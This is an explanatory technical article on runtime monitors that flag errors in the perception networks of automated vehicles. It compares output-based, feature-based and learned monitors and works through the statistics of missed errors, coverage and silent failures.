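# Safety monitors that share features with the perception network they guard

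## What is a perception monitor, and what does it share with the network it guards?

A perception monitor runs beside a neural network in a car, drone or robot and raises an alarm when the network's output is unreliable. The monitored network, called the primary network, turns camera images or laser scans into a description of the surroundings, and the vehicle acts on that description. Such networks make mistakes without any outward sign, and engineers cannot test them beforehand on every street and in all weather, so they add a check that works while the vehicle is moving. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, interpret the EU AI Act and the automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800 as explicitly calling for such checks.

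Many monitors take their evidence from the primary network itself, using its confidence scores or the numbers it uses internally to represent an image. This takes little extra computation and is often informative. But if a pedestrian has no effect on those numbers, the pedestrian may be missing from the monitor's evidence as well as from the network's output. The main open question about this design is how often that happens and whether a more separate monitor does better.

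### A pedestrian detector and its parts

An automated car with a forward camera may use a detector that receives an image several times a second and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle) and a confidence score. The car brakes if a pedestrian's box lies in its path. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a small system of this type, SMIRK, and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Its detector has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, and it learned a single class, pedestrian, from simulated images.

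*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a network as a chain of functions, in which each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The large early part of the chain, called the backbone, turns the image into features, which are the list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. In a detector like SMIRK's, a middle part called the neck combines features at several scales, so that the detector can find both a pedestrian who fills the frame and one who is a few pixels high. The output head then computes the boxes and the class scores.

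Logits are the raw class scores. In a standard image classifier, they are weighted sums of the last layer's features. *CORE* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, writes this as ℓ = Wz, where z is the features and W is the weights. A final function converts the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that people read as probabilities. The step from z to ℓ loses information. ResNet-50, a common backbone, ends in 2,048 features, and a classifier with three classes reduces them to three logits, so two images with quite different features can have identical logits. A monitor that uses features therefore has more information than one that uses logits, though both are limited to what the backbone kept.

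Cheng and colleagues list four ways in which a detector's output can be wrong: it misses an object, reports one that is not there, gives an object the wrong class, or draws the box too large or too small. Comparing the output with correct labels exposes all of these errors on a test set, but there are no labels on the road, so a monitor has to infer errors from indirect signs. Missed objects are especially hard to detect because there may be no box to inspect. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, give the example of a detector that appears to work reliably but misses a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked vehicle. The planning software then has no information that the pedestrian is there, and if the monitor raises no alarm either, the result is a silent failure.

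### What an alarm sets off

For each frame, a typical monitor computes a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The formula for the score varies considerably between monitors. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes an early version of SMIRK, which was planned to respond to an alarm by disregarding the detector's output and asking the driver to take over. A car without an attentive driver needs a different response. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) mentions a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as slowing down and stopping, or a query to a human operator. Another option is to switch to a simpler controller or a backup sensor.

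Responding to an alarm carries its own risks. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a handover is hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They favour simple fallback controllers, but these are hard to design without using the same kind of network that has just become suspect. Unnecessary braking can also cause a rear-end collision. Engineers therefore have to track both coverage, the share of the primary network's errors that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, the share of cases needing no alarm that trigger one. Lowering the alarm threshold increases coverage but also increases the false-alarm rate.

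A monitor's delay also matters. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception system that processes ten frames a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, so if a monitor needs five frames to react, the car has about seven metres less in which to brake.

### Unfamiliar, unsure or wrong

A monitor may be built to detect unfamiliar inputs, uncertain predictions by the network, or wrong predictions. One of these can easily occur without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

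An unfamiliar or out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates two kinds of change. Semantic shift brings in kinds of object that the network never learned to name, such as a dog crossing the road in front of a detector that has no class for dogs. Covariate shift changes the appearance of things and leaves the correct labels as they were. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the case of a network that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In their notation p(x), the distribution of inputs, changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The two can of course occur together, as when the dog crosses at night. (Usage varies: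 Ferreira and colleagues call a new class a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in odd forms, such as an overturned truck.)

A network's scores indicate uncertainty when they are low or spread over several classes, but unfamiliar inputs do not reliably produce such scores. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tested them on 10,000 pictures of clothing. About 4,000 of the pictures received a digit label with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

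A high confidence score does not prove that a detector's output is correct. Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether the highest confidence score a laser-scan detector gave in each frame could warn of missed objects, treating a low score as suspicious. The usual measure for such a test is AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, where 0.5 is chance. The confidence score reached 0.436, which is worse than chance. This is probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and among many objects there is usually one that gets a very high score.

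*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines exactly when a network is wrong. Let f be the network and Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x. The scope of the network is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and the ideal monitor raises an alarm on every input outside the scope and on no others. The scope is specific to one network, so retraining the network will probably change the scope, and the ideal monitor with it.

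Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate different ways perception can fail. A Chinese sign in front of a car built for Europe lies outside the operational design domain, the conditions for which the designers intended the system. A rare European sign lies inside that domain, but the training images barely cover it. A detector may also fail to learn another sign because of how engineers tuned its training, so its output is wrong even though the input is familiar.

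Monitors that use a network's features or outputs mix these conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, observe that features carry information about both the image and the network's interpretation of it, so an anomaly may mean an odd image or a misreading of an ordinary one. They would keep the name "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input, and judge all other monitors by whether they catch the network's errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a stronger criticism, arguing that methods based on features or logits detect atypical representations and unconfident predictions rather than foreign inputs, and that this mismatch causes errors that cannot be removed. For the car, Dario and colleagues'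 standard seems right, because a foggy frame needs no alarm if the detector finds everybody in it.

### From shared outputs to separate sensors

Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, distinguishes monitoring of the input, of the output and of the internal "situation representation", according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026). The place where a monitor reads is only part of what it shares, though. Training data and sensors matter as well. Roughly from most sharing to least, the designs are these:

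| Design of the monitor | What it shares with the primary network | What it has of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the output | Sensor, training data, backbone, output head | A threshold or a set of rules |
| Reads frozen features | Sensor, training data, backbone | A small add-on network or statistical test |
| Learns jointly with the network | Sensor, training data, backbone, training run | An extra output |
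| Has its own network, same training data | Sensor, training data | A backbone |
| Has its own pretrained features | Sensor, often some training data | A backbone and the data behind it |
| Has its own sensor | The scene, sometimes the network too | A second view of the scene |

Output-only monitors can be as simple as a cut-off on the confidence score. Others apply rules across frames, for example, that an object should not repeatedly appear and disappear.

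"Frozen" features come from a trained network whose weights are no longer updated. Yatbaz and colleagues summarise each channel of the detector's features with five statistics, such as its mean and maximum. A small network takes the summaries from several successive frames and learns to predict whether the detector has missed an object. Keser and Knoll do something similar for camera images, using features from four stages of the backbone and an add-on that learns how much weight to give each stage.

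In joint training, the primary network learns to return its prediction with either a measure of trust or an option to reject the input. Whether joint training belongs where the table puts it is debatable. It can push the backbone to keep information that only the monitor needs, which a monitor added to frozen features cannot do, but one bad training run damages both the network and the monitor.

SMIRK's own monitor is a separate network, an autoencoder trained on the same images as the detector. It compresses an image by about 97 percent and then tries to rebuild it. A large rebuilding error marks the image as unlike the training images. Borg and colleagues found the results for close-up images highly unreliable and use the monitor only for objects at least 10 metres away. Ferreira and colleagues worry more generally that two networks trained on the same data may not learn the same features,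 so the autoencoder may generalise differently from the network it guards. Someone looking for an independent check might count that difference as an advantage.

Zimmermann and colleagues use features from outside the detector, taken from DINO, a foundation model (a large network pretrained on broad data whose features serve many tasks). Their monitor learns to compare DINO's features with the detector's and raises an alarm when the two diverge. The monitor is a hybrid because it still uses the detector's features.

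A monitor with its own sensor can still share much of the network it guards. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes one system that locates the road from the geometry of laser points and compares the result with a camera network's output. This check shares little with the camera network. Another system adds a second camera but shares the entire detector, which it runs on both images to look for disagreements.

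### Why engineers share

The most obvious reason for a monitor to reuse the detector's features is that the detector has already computed them. The best version of Yatbaz and colleagues' add-on has about 419,000 parameters and takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. That time excludes extracting and summarising the features, but summarising them takes less than a millisecond on a fast graphics card. Keser and Knoll's add-on has 1.8 million parameters and also runs in under a millisecond. DINO, by comparison, has 86 million parameters and has to process the image alongside the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that this adds significant overhead and suggest running the check only every few frames, which would bring back the problem of delay. Yatbaz and colleagues also note that fitting extra sensors purely for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production vehicles.

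A monitor added to frozen features is also easier to maintain, because the detector stays unchanged and there is no second backbone to train, test and update. Joint training loses much of this advantage, since any change to the monitor means retraining the whole model. Even an add-on monitor needs refitting when the detector is updated, because it was fitted to the features of one version.

The most interesting reason to share features is that they give the monitor information about the particular network it guards. Ferreira and colleagues note that networks trained on the same data still behave differently on new inputs. A monitor that uses only the image has no direct way to tell which pedestrians a particular detector has difficulty detecting, whereas one that reads the features has direct access to what the detector represents. If the ideal monitor is specific to one network, as the definition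 by scope implies, that access is very useful, though it is limited to what the features contain.

The safety argument for a monitor rests on multiplying two rates. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000, and the monitor overlooks one bad frame in 100, a silent failure should occur in only one frame in 100,000. This product is correct only if the monitor overlooks the detector's errors no more often than it overlooked bad frames in engineers' tests, and sharing features with the detector puts that assumption in doubt.

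## How do monitors turn a network's scores and features into an alarm?

The formulas for a monitor's suspicion score fall into a few families, which differ in what they use from the primary network and what they store from its training data. Researchers developed most of them between 2016 and 2022 for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. The problem of the missing box arises only with detectors, because a classifier always returns an answer that a monitor can score.

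### Setting the threshold

Engineers usually set the threshold using only images that resemble the training data but were not used in training. They compute a suspicion score for each image and choose the value that 95 percent of the scores fall below. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives 95 percent as the typical figure. With 1,000 such images, 50 would set off an alarm.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is convenient for comparing methods but far too high for a car. At ten frames a second, it means a false alarm every two seconds on average on ordinary roads. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers even 1 percent unacceptable for automated driving.

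Raising the threshold makes the monitor catch fewer unfamiliar images, and engineers can't tell how many fewer from familiar images alone. They can add unfamiliar images to estimate how many the monitor catches, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of image they added. Papers on OOD detection often report the share of unfamiliar images that get past a 95 percent threshold. They call this share the false positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive answer. For safety purposes it is a miss rate, so a value of 30 percent means that the monitor raises no alarm on 30 of every 100 unfamiliar images.

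### Scores from the output

The simplest monitor uses the network's highest class probability. Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over all classes. If a network gives the classes pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle the logits 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. They add up to 58.3, so the probability of "pedestrian" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.936. The monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability falls below a threshold, and it stores nothing else from training.

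Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the network's top class probability as a baseline score. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The probabilities were misleading, though. Wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average top probability of 80 percent, and a digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91 percent. Real digits usually scored even higher than the noise, so the AUROC for telling them apart was still 0.90. The score is useful for ranking inputs, but a score of 0.91 does not mean a 91 percent chance of being right, so engineers have to set the threshold from data.

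Dividing all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax makes the probabilities less extreme. With a temperature of 3, the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.613 instead of 0.936. Cheng and colleagues' tutorial on monitoring applies this temperature to the digit network that had confidently labelled pictures of clothing. Rejecting images with a top probability below 0.6 then removed a large part of the clothing and kept the network's performance on digits. ODIN, a method by Liang, Li and Srikant, combines temperature with a small change to the image that raises the top score, on the assumption that the score rises more for familiar images.

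Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. If one adds 10 to each logit in the example, to get 14, 11 and 10, every probability stays the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(ℓᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of class i, the sum runs over all classes, and the general formula's temperature is set to 1. For the logits 4, 1 and 0, the log-sum-exp is log 58.3 = 4.07, so the energy is −4.07. For the logits 14, 11 and 10, the energy is −14.07. The monitor raises an alarm when the energy is too high, because training a classifier tends to push the energy of the training images down. Like the softmax monitor, it stores only a threshold.

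The logarithm of the softmax score, which is the top probability, equals the energy plus the highest logit. In the example, this is −4.07 + 4 = −0.07. Familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two effects partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number, which the network had never learned to classify. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of the softmax score reduced the average miss rate from 51 to 33 percent, although the AUROC fell slightly on two of the six.

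*TriScore* (2026) points out another weakness of energy. Some classes get large logits on familiar images whether or not the evidence for them is strong. If the pedestrian logit averages 3 over all familiar images, a logit of 4 is not very informative. The method therefore stores each class's average logit and subtracts it before computing the energy.

### Distances between features

Output scores miss any information in the features that does not affect the logits. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers altered images drastically but changed the features only in directions that do not affect the logits. The images resembled nothing in the training data, yet the network remained highly confident about them. A monitor that measures distances between features can in principle detect such images.

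The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature lies from the average feature of a class, relative to how much the features normally vary. If z is the feature, μ the class average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary separately and together, the squared distance is:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

When the features vary independently, a monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance by dividing each feature's squared difference from the class average by that feature's variance and adding up the results. For a feature vector of (2, 2), a class average of (0, 0) and variances of 1 and 4, the result is 4/1 + 4/4 = 5, compared with an ordinary squared distance of 8. The second feature contributes less because a difference of 2 is quite normal for it.

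The covariance matrix matters more when features vary together. Suppose both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, so a high value of one feature usually comes with a high value of the other. The point (2, 2) then has a squared distance of about 4, while (2, −2) has a squared distance of 80 because its coordinates, though unremarkable individually, are very unusual in combination.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a monitor. It stores one average for each class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, and its suspicion score is the distance to the nearest class. The full version computes this score at several layers and adds the results, using weights fitted on validation samples. It also changes the image slightly, much as ODIN does. For a CIFAR-10 network,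 softmax caught 32 percent of house-number photographs at the 95 percent threshold. The distance in the last layer's features caught 55 percent, and the additions in the full version raised that to 96 percent.

The Mahalanobis monitor assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption statistically and found that it did not hold for their network. Their own monitor does not need the assumption. It rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from a new image's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored vectors of all the training images. Engineers again set the threshold so that about 95 percent of familiar images pass.

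For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used k = 50. The monitor has to store 50,000 vectors of 512 numbers each, which is far more than a few averages and a matrix, although they note that modern search software can go through even very large collections in milliseconds. With the same network, the average miss rate on unfamiliar images was 29 percent for nearest neighbours, 38 percent for both Mahalanobis distance and energy, and 58 percent for softmax. (It fell to 11 percent for nearest neighbours when the network's own training pulled images of the same class together.)

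The miss rates behind these averages vary widely between datasets. The Mahalanobis monitor missed 9 percent of house numbers but 84 percent of images from Places365, a collection of scenes, whereas the nearest-neighbour monitor missed 28 and 48 percent. An engineer who tested only on house numbers would have chosen the Mahalanobis monitor, which did much worse on scenes.

### Combining features and logits

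Scores that use only features can also lose information. Wang and colleagues found that scores that ignored the classes worked well on pictures of textures but less well on iNaturalist, where telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones requires fine distinctions between classes. Their method, ViM (virtual-logit matching), therefore combines features with logits.

ViM first shifts the origin of the features so that the logits are weighted sums with no constant term. It then finds the principal subspace, the directions that account for most of the variation in the training features. The part of a new feature outside this subspace is its residual. For example, if training features have three numbers and vary far more in the first two than in the third, the principal subspace may be the plane of the first two. The feature (2, 1, 3) would then have a residual of length 3.

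The method treats a long residual as evidence for an additional class, "unfamiliar". It multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to get a virtual logit, appends this to the real logits and applies softmax. The constant is the average top logit on training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the virtual logit on a similar scale to the real ones. If these averages are 4 and 2, then α = 2. An image with logits 4, 1 and 0 and a residual of length 1 then has a virtual logit of 2, and "unfamiliar" gets a probability of 0.11. If the residual has length 3 instead, the virtual logit is 6 and the probability is 0.87.

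These two images have identical logits, so softmax and energy scores cannot distinguish them. ViM ranks images in the same order as the sum of the virtual logit and the energy, which is −2.07 for one image and 1.93 for the other. The monitor has to store the subspace, α and a threshold. For one large classifier, Wang and colleagues report that ViM's AUROC averaged 0.909 across four collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method they tried.

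### Records of neuron activity

Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of software mathematically, designed monitors that record the network's internal states that occurred during training and raise an alarm on any other state.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which neurons are on and which are off. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, so a layer of 40 such neurons produces a string of 40 ones and zeros for each image. For every class, the monitor stores the strings of all the training images that the network classified correctly. It raises an alarm when a new image's string is not among those stored for the predicted class. A compact data structure makes this check fast, but in practice it can handle only about 200 neurons.

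Requiring an exact match would cause too many alarms, so the monitor also accepts strings that differ from a stored one in up to γ positions. If the monitor has stored 001 and γ is 1, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka set this threshold by increasing γ step by step on labelled validation images until an alarm was fairly likely to indicate a wrong answer.

On handwritten digits, the network was wrong on 1.19 percent of the validation images. With exact matching, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66 percent of images, and about one alarm in nine was for a wrong answer. With γ = 2, it raised an alarm on 0.6 percent, and almost one in three was for a wrong answer. Based on these figures, the monitor caught about 69 percent of the network's errors with exact matching, but only about 16 percent with γ = 2.

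The monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the range of values that each neuron took during training, and these ranges together form a box. In the paper's worked example, the training inputs of one class produced values from 0 to 0.04 in one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in another. When the network assigns a new input to this class, the monitor accepts it only if both neurons' values lie within these ranges.

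A box can contain a lot of space where no data fall. For the two correlated features described above, a box from −3 to 3 in each direction would accept the point (2, −2), which is very unusual by Mahalanobis distance. Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by grouping the values of each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. To get fewer alarms, engineers can add a margin to the ranges or allow a few neurons to have values outside them.

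### What the proofs cover

Monitors that record neuron activity come with mathematical guarantees. Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor never rejects an input used to build it. For monitors that store on/off patterns, an alarm guarantees that the new pattern differs from every stored one in more than γ positions. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than one with only statistical support.

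Cheng extended the guarantee to small disturbances. His method takes each training image, or its values at an early layer, and computes how much the monitored neurons' values could change if every number changed by at most Δ. The monitor accepts the whole range. An alarm therefore proves that no training image lies within Δ of the new one. On a laboratory race track, this reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, and the monitor still detected darkness, construction sites and ice at roughly the same rate as before.

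These guarantees apply only when the monitor raises an alarm. As Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge, a point inside a box may belong to a different class. When the network misses a pedestrian, the frame can still produce values well within the recorded ranges, and the monitor can accept it without violating any proof. Enlarging the accepted set, as the method for small disturbances does, can only remove alarms. Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised very few warnings of any kind.

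A box monitor can also support a proof about the network's output. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues explains how engineers can verify that no values inside the box lead the later layers to an output on a list of unsafe ones. On the road, the monitor checks that the values stay inside the box. As long as they do, the monitor raises no alarm and the output is guaranteed not to be on the list. However, the proof covers only the layers after the box. If the backbone turns a street with a pedestrian into the same values as an empty street, the later layers will give the output for an empty street, and the proof will still hold.

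### When there is no box to score

A detector typically produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score, and then deletes those that score low or overlap a better candidate. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the candidate for a half-hidden pedestrian scores 0.2. The detector deletes it, leaving only two parked cars in the final list, with scores of 0.97 and 0.95. A softmax or energy monitor that works box by box will score only the two cars and raise no alarm, because the list could be the same if no pedestrian were there. *Failing to Learn* (2017), a paper about perception failures in self-driving cars, noted that earlier methods for predicting vision errors could not directly flag missed objects in object detection.

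A monitor that also used the deleted candidates might catch this pedestrian, but not one for whom the detector produced no candidate. Rahman and colleagues instead describe a system that tracks detected objects across successive frames and treats a gap in an object's track as a possible miss. The detector must find the object at least once, so tracking alone cannot reveal a pedestrian who never had a box.

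A monitor can use features to check parts of an image that have no boxes. In most camera networks the features form a grid, and each cell describes one region of the image. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses this in a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. The monitor compares each cell with a library of features from the training images and averages the distances to the k nearest ones. These averages form a map of how suspicious each region of the image is.

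A map of how far each cell's features are from the training data is good for finding strange objects, but a missed pedestrian may look ordinary. The features in that pedestrian's cell can then be close to those of pedestrians in the training images, so the distance will be small. The danger is that the features resemble a pedestrian but the network outputs no box, and the distance does not measure that combination.

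### Learning from the network's errors

A learned monitor can pick up such combinations because it trains on examples of the primary network's own errors. Researchers often call this approach introspection. When the primary network is an object detector, engineers run the finished detector on labelled images, compare its output with the labels, and mark whether it made an error on each frame. A missed pedestrian counts as an error even though the detector returned no box. They also save the detector's activations, the values its neurons took on each frame, and train a small network to predict the mark from them.

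After training, such a monitor keeps the learned weights. Its output is usually a number between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a threshold using additional labelled frames. Because these frames include errors, engineers can estimate coverage as well as the false-alarm rate, though the coverage estimate applies only to errors like those in the frames.

A monitor can learn a target other than a simple yes or no. Rahman and colleagues describe monitors that predict whether a detector's accuracy on an image will fall below a set level, and one that uses particular locations in the feature grid to find missed objects. They also describe ConfidNet, which learns to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. If the object is a pedestrian and the classifier gives 0.6 to "vehicle" and 0.3 to "pedestrian", the softmax score is 0.6 but ConfidNet's target is 0.3. On the road,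 ConfidNet estimates this value from the features.

Features from several layers may be more informative than features from one. Keser and Knoll argue that early layers keep the fine detail needed to detect small or partly hidden objects, while late layers represent the scene as a whole. Their add-on learns layer weights, which engineers can inspect to see which layers best indicate errors.

A good primary network makes few errors for a monitor to learn from, especially on its own training images. The traffic-sign network that Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka trained misclassified 0.02 percent of its training images and 3.27 percent of its validation images. A learned monitor therefore needs labelled images that the primary network did not train on, and even those may not include the rare errors that matter most.

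*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) dealt with this shortage by adding artificial errors. The monitor takes activations from five points in a ResNet-50 classifier and summarises each point in 112 numbers. It trains first on natural errors, then on rotated, shifted or noisy images, and finally on images altered to fool the classifier. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting values, the AUROC on natural CIFAR-10 errors was 0.909, 0.500 (no better than chance) and 0.962.

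Arunan J reports an average AUROC of 0.790 for the learned monitor and 0.505 for softmax on the same errors. This comparison probably exaggerates the monitor's benefit, because Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained 0.93 with softmax on CIFAR-10 errors, using a different network of similar accuracy.

### Which methods do best now?

No family of methods has clearly displaced the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found in 2025 that simple scores such as softmax still tended to match the best results for recognising unfamiliar images with a classifier, even on more demanding benchmarks. Some newer methods combine several signals. *TriScore*, from October 2026, uses an energy score, a test based on the boundaries between classes, and a check for consistency across transformed copies of the image.

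The evidence for learned monitors is stronger in work on driving. Keser and Knoll report the best results so far for predicting the errors of camera-based detectors on the road-scene datasets KITTI and BDD100K. Their monitor, which uses several layers, outperformed single-layer monitors with more than one type of detector. These results are hard to compare with those for classifiers because they measure how well a monitor predicts errors, not how well it recognises unfamiliar images.

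## What does it mean for a network and its monitor to fail together?

A network and its monitor fail together when the network makes an error and the monitor raises no alarm. The probability of such a silent failure is:

P(silent failure) = P(error) × P(no alarm | error)

The last factor is the share of the network's errors that the monitor misses, and coverage is one minus this miss rate. The formula is always true, but engineers misapply it when they use a miss rate measured on something other than the network's errors.

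### Two kinds of independence

A safety monitor is useful only if its alarms depend strongly on the network's errors. If alarms and errors are statistically independent, the monitor catches errors only by chance. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 frames and its monitor raises an alarm on a random 5 percent of frames. The monitor will catch only 5 percent of the misses, so the rate of silent failures will fall only from 0.001 to 0.00095 per frame.

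Some real monitors do little better than chance. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) built a monitor from the features of a small image classifier and tested it on photographs with normal and altered brightness. Their figures imply that it raised an alarm on about 23 percent of the classifier's errors and about 23 percent of its correct answers.

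Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, included a random monitor in a comparison on road scenes. The other monitors learned to predict a detector's errors from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. The random monitor caught about 51 percent of the errors, a decision tree 47 percent and a simple probabilistic classifier 39 percent. The monitor that the paper proposes caught only about 4 percent, but with very few false alarms. (These percentages are approximate, because the published figures imply a somewhat different error rate for each monitor.)

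A safety argument needs a different kind of independence. The monitor's miss rate on test material must also hold for the errors of the particular network in the car.

### Multiplying the wrong numbers

Suppose a team knows that its detector misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 frames. The team tests the monitor on a benchmark of unfamiliar images, and the monitor flags 95 percent of them. The team takes the remaining 5 percent as the monitor's miss rate and computes 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one silent failure in 20,000 frames.

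But on ordinary streets, the detector may mostly miss half-hidden pedestrians, which the benchmark does not contain. If the monitor catches only 40 percent of these misses, the true rate is 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, twelve times higher. At ten frames a second, that is a silent failure about every three minutes on average, instead of every 33.

The benchmark result does not limit how large this mistake can be. Popov and Strigini's *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* (2010) analyses programs that have a separate checker for their output, and shows that the checker's coverage can in principle take any value between 0 and 1 when the mix of faults or inputs changes. A checker's coverage cannot even be defined without specifying the program it checks, or a population of such programs.

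Even if engineers test the monitor on the right errors, they can misjudge it by averaging the results wrongly. Suppose half of all frames come from night driving, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 2 of 10,000 frames by day and 18 of 10,000 by night. The overall error rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the monitor catches 90 percent of the misses by day and 30 percent by night, a simple average puts its coverage at 60 percent and the silent failure rate at 0.0004. But nine in ten misses happen at night, so its actual coverage is 36 percent and the silent failure rate is 0.00064.

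Popov and Strigini's model gives the correction:

P(silent failure) = P(error) × (1 − average coverage) − Cov(error rate, coverage)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when coverage tends to be low in the conditions where errors are common. Here it is −0.00024, exactly the difference between the two results. Darkness is a common cause that makes both the detector and the monitor worse. If the monitor worked better at night than by day, the covariance would be positive and the simple product too pessimistic. (A similar term appears in models of two redundant networks that do the same job.)

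### Coverage changes when the network does

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call it illusory to expect to measure a monitor's coverage once and keep using that figure as the network changes. In their simulation, a neural network drove a car while a monitor used a laser scanner and conventional software to brake before collisions. They ran five successive versions of the network through 2,400 scenarios each, then replayed the runs to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented.

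In the lightest traffic, the car without the monitor crashed 0.50 times per kilometre using the network's second version and 0.29 times using its fifth. But the monitor's coverage fell from 76 to 57 percent, so the car with the monitor crashed slightly more often using the fifth version (0.125 times per kilometre, up from 0.120). With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 percent less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18 percent more often when both did. Averaged over all traffic levels, a team that reused the second version's coverage figure would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent.

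The likely reason is that training removed many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent and left more of those it could not. Shared features cannot explain the result, because the monitor had its own sensor and no neural network. Terrosi and colleagues stress that their simulated car was immature and that the numbers do not carry over to real vehicles. Still, their example shows that a coverage figure may no longer hold after the network is retrained, even when the monitor is largely separate from it.

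### How many errors a test needs

The direct solution is to measure what fraction of the network's own errors the monitor catches. If a monitor's true miss rate were 5 percent, it would catch n independent errors in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 59. A test in which the monitor catches 59 out of 59 errors therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below 5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299 errors without a miss. If the monitor misses one error, showing that the miss rate is below 5 percent takes 93 errors instead of 59.

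If a detector makes one error per 1,000 frames, a team needs about 59,000 independent labelled frames to find 59 errors and about 299,000 to find 299. Testing a better detector takes more frames because its errors are rarer.

Discovering that coverage is poor takes much less data. A monitor with 40 percent coverage will miss about six of the first ten errors, whereas one with 95 percent coverage would miss that many only about three times in a million. About 10,000 frames would probably have exposed the mistake in the example.

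Measuring the two factors separately does not in itself save any testing. Finding 59 errors takes about 60,000 independent frames, and a team that saw no silent failure in that many frames could conclude directly, with the same confidence, that the silent failure rate is below 0.00005. Separate measurement saves testing only if the team can get errors faster than they occur in ordinary driving, for example by using a benchmark or adding artificial fog to images.

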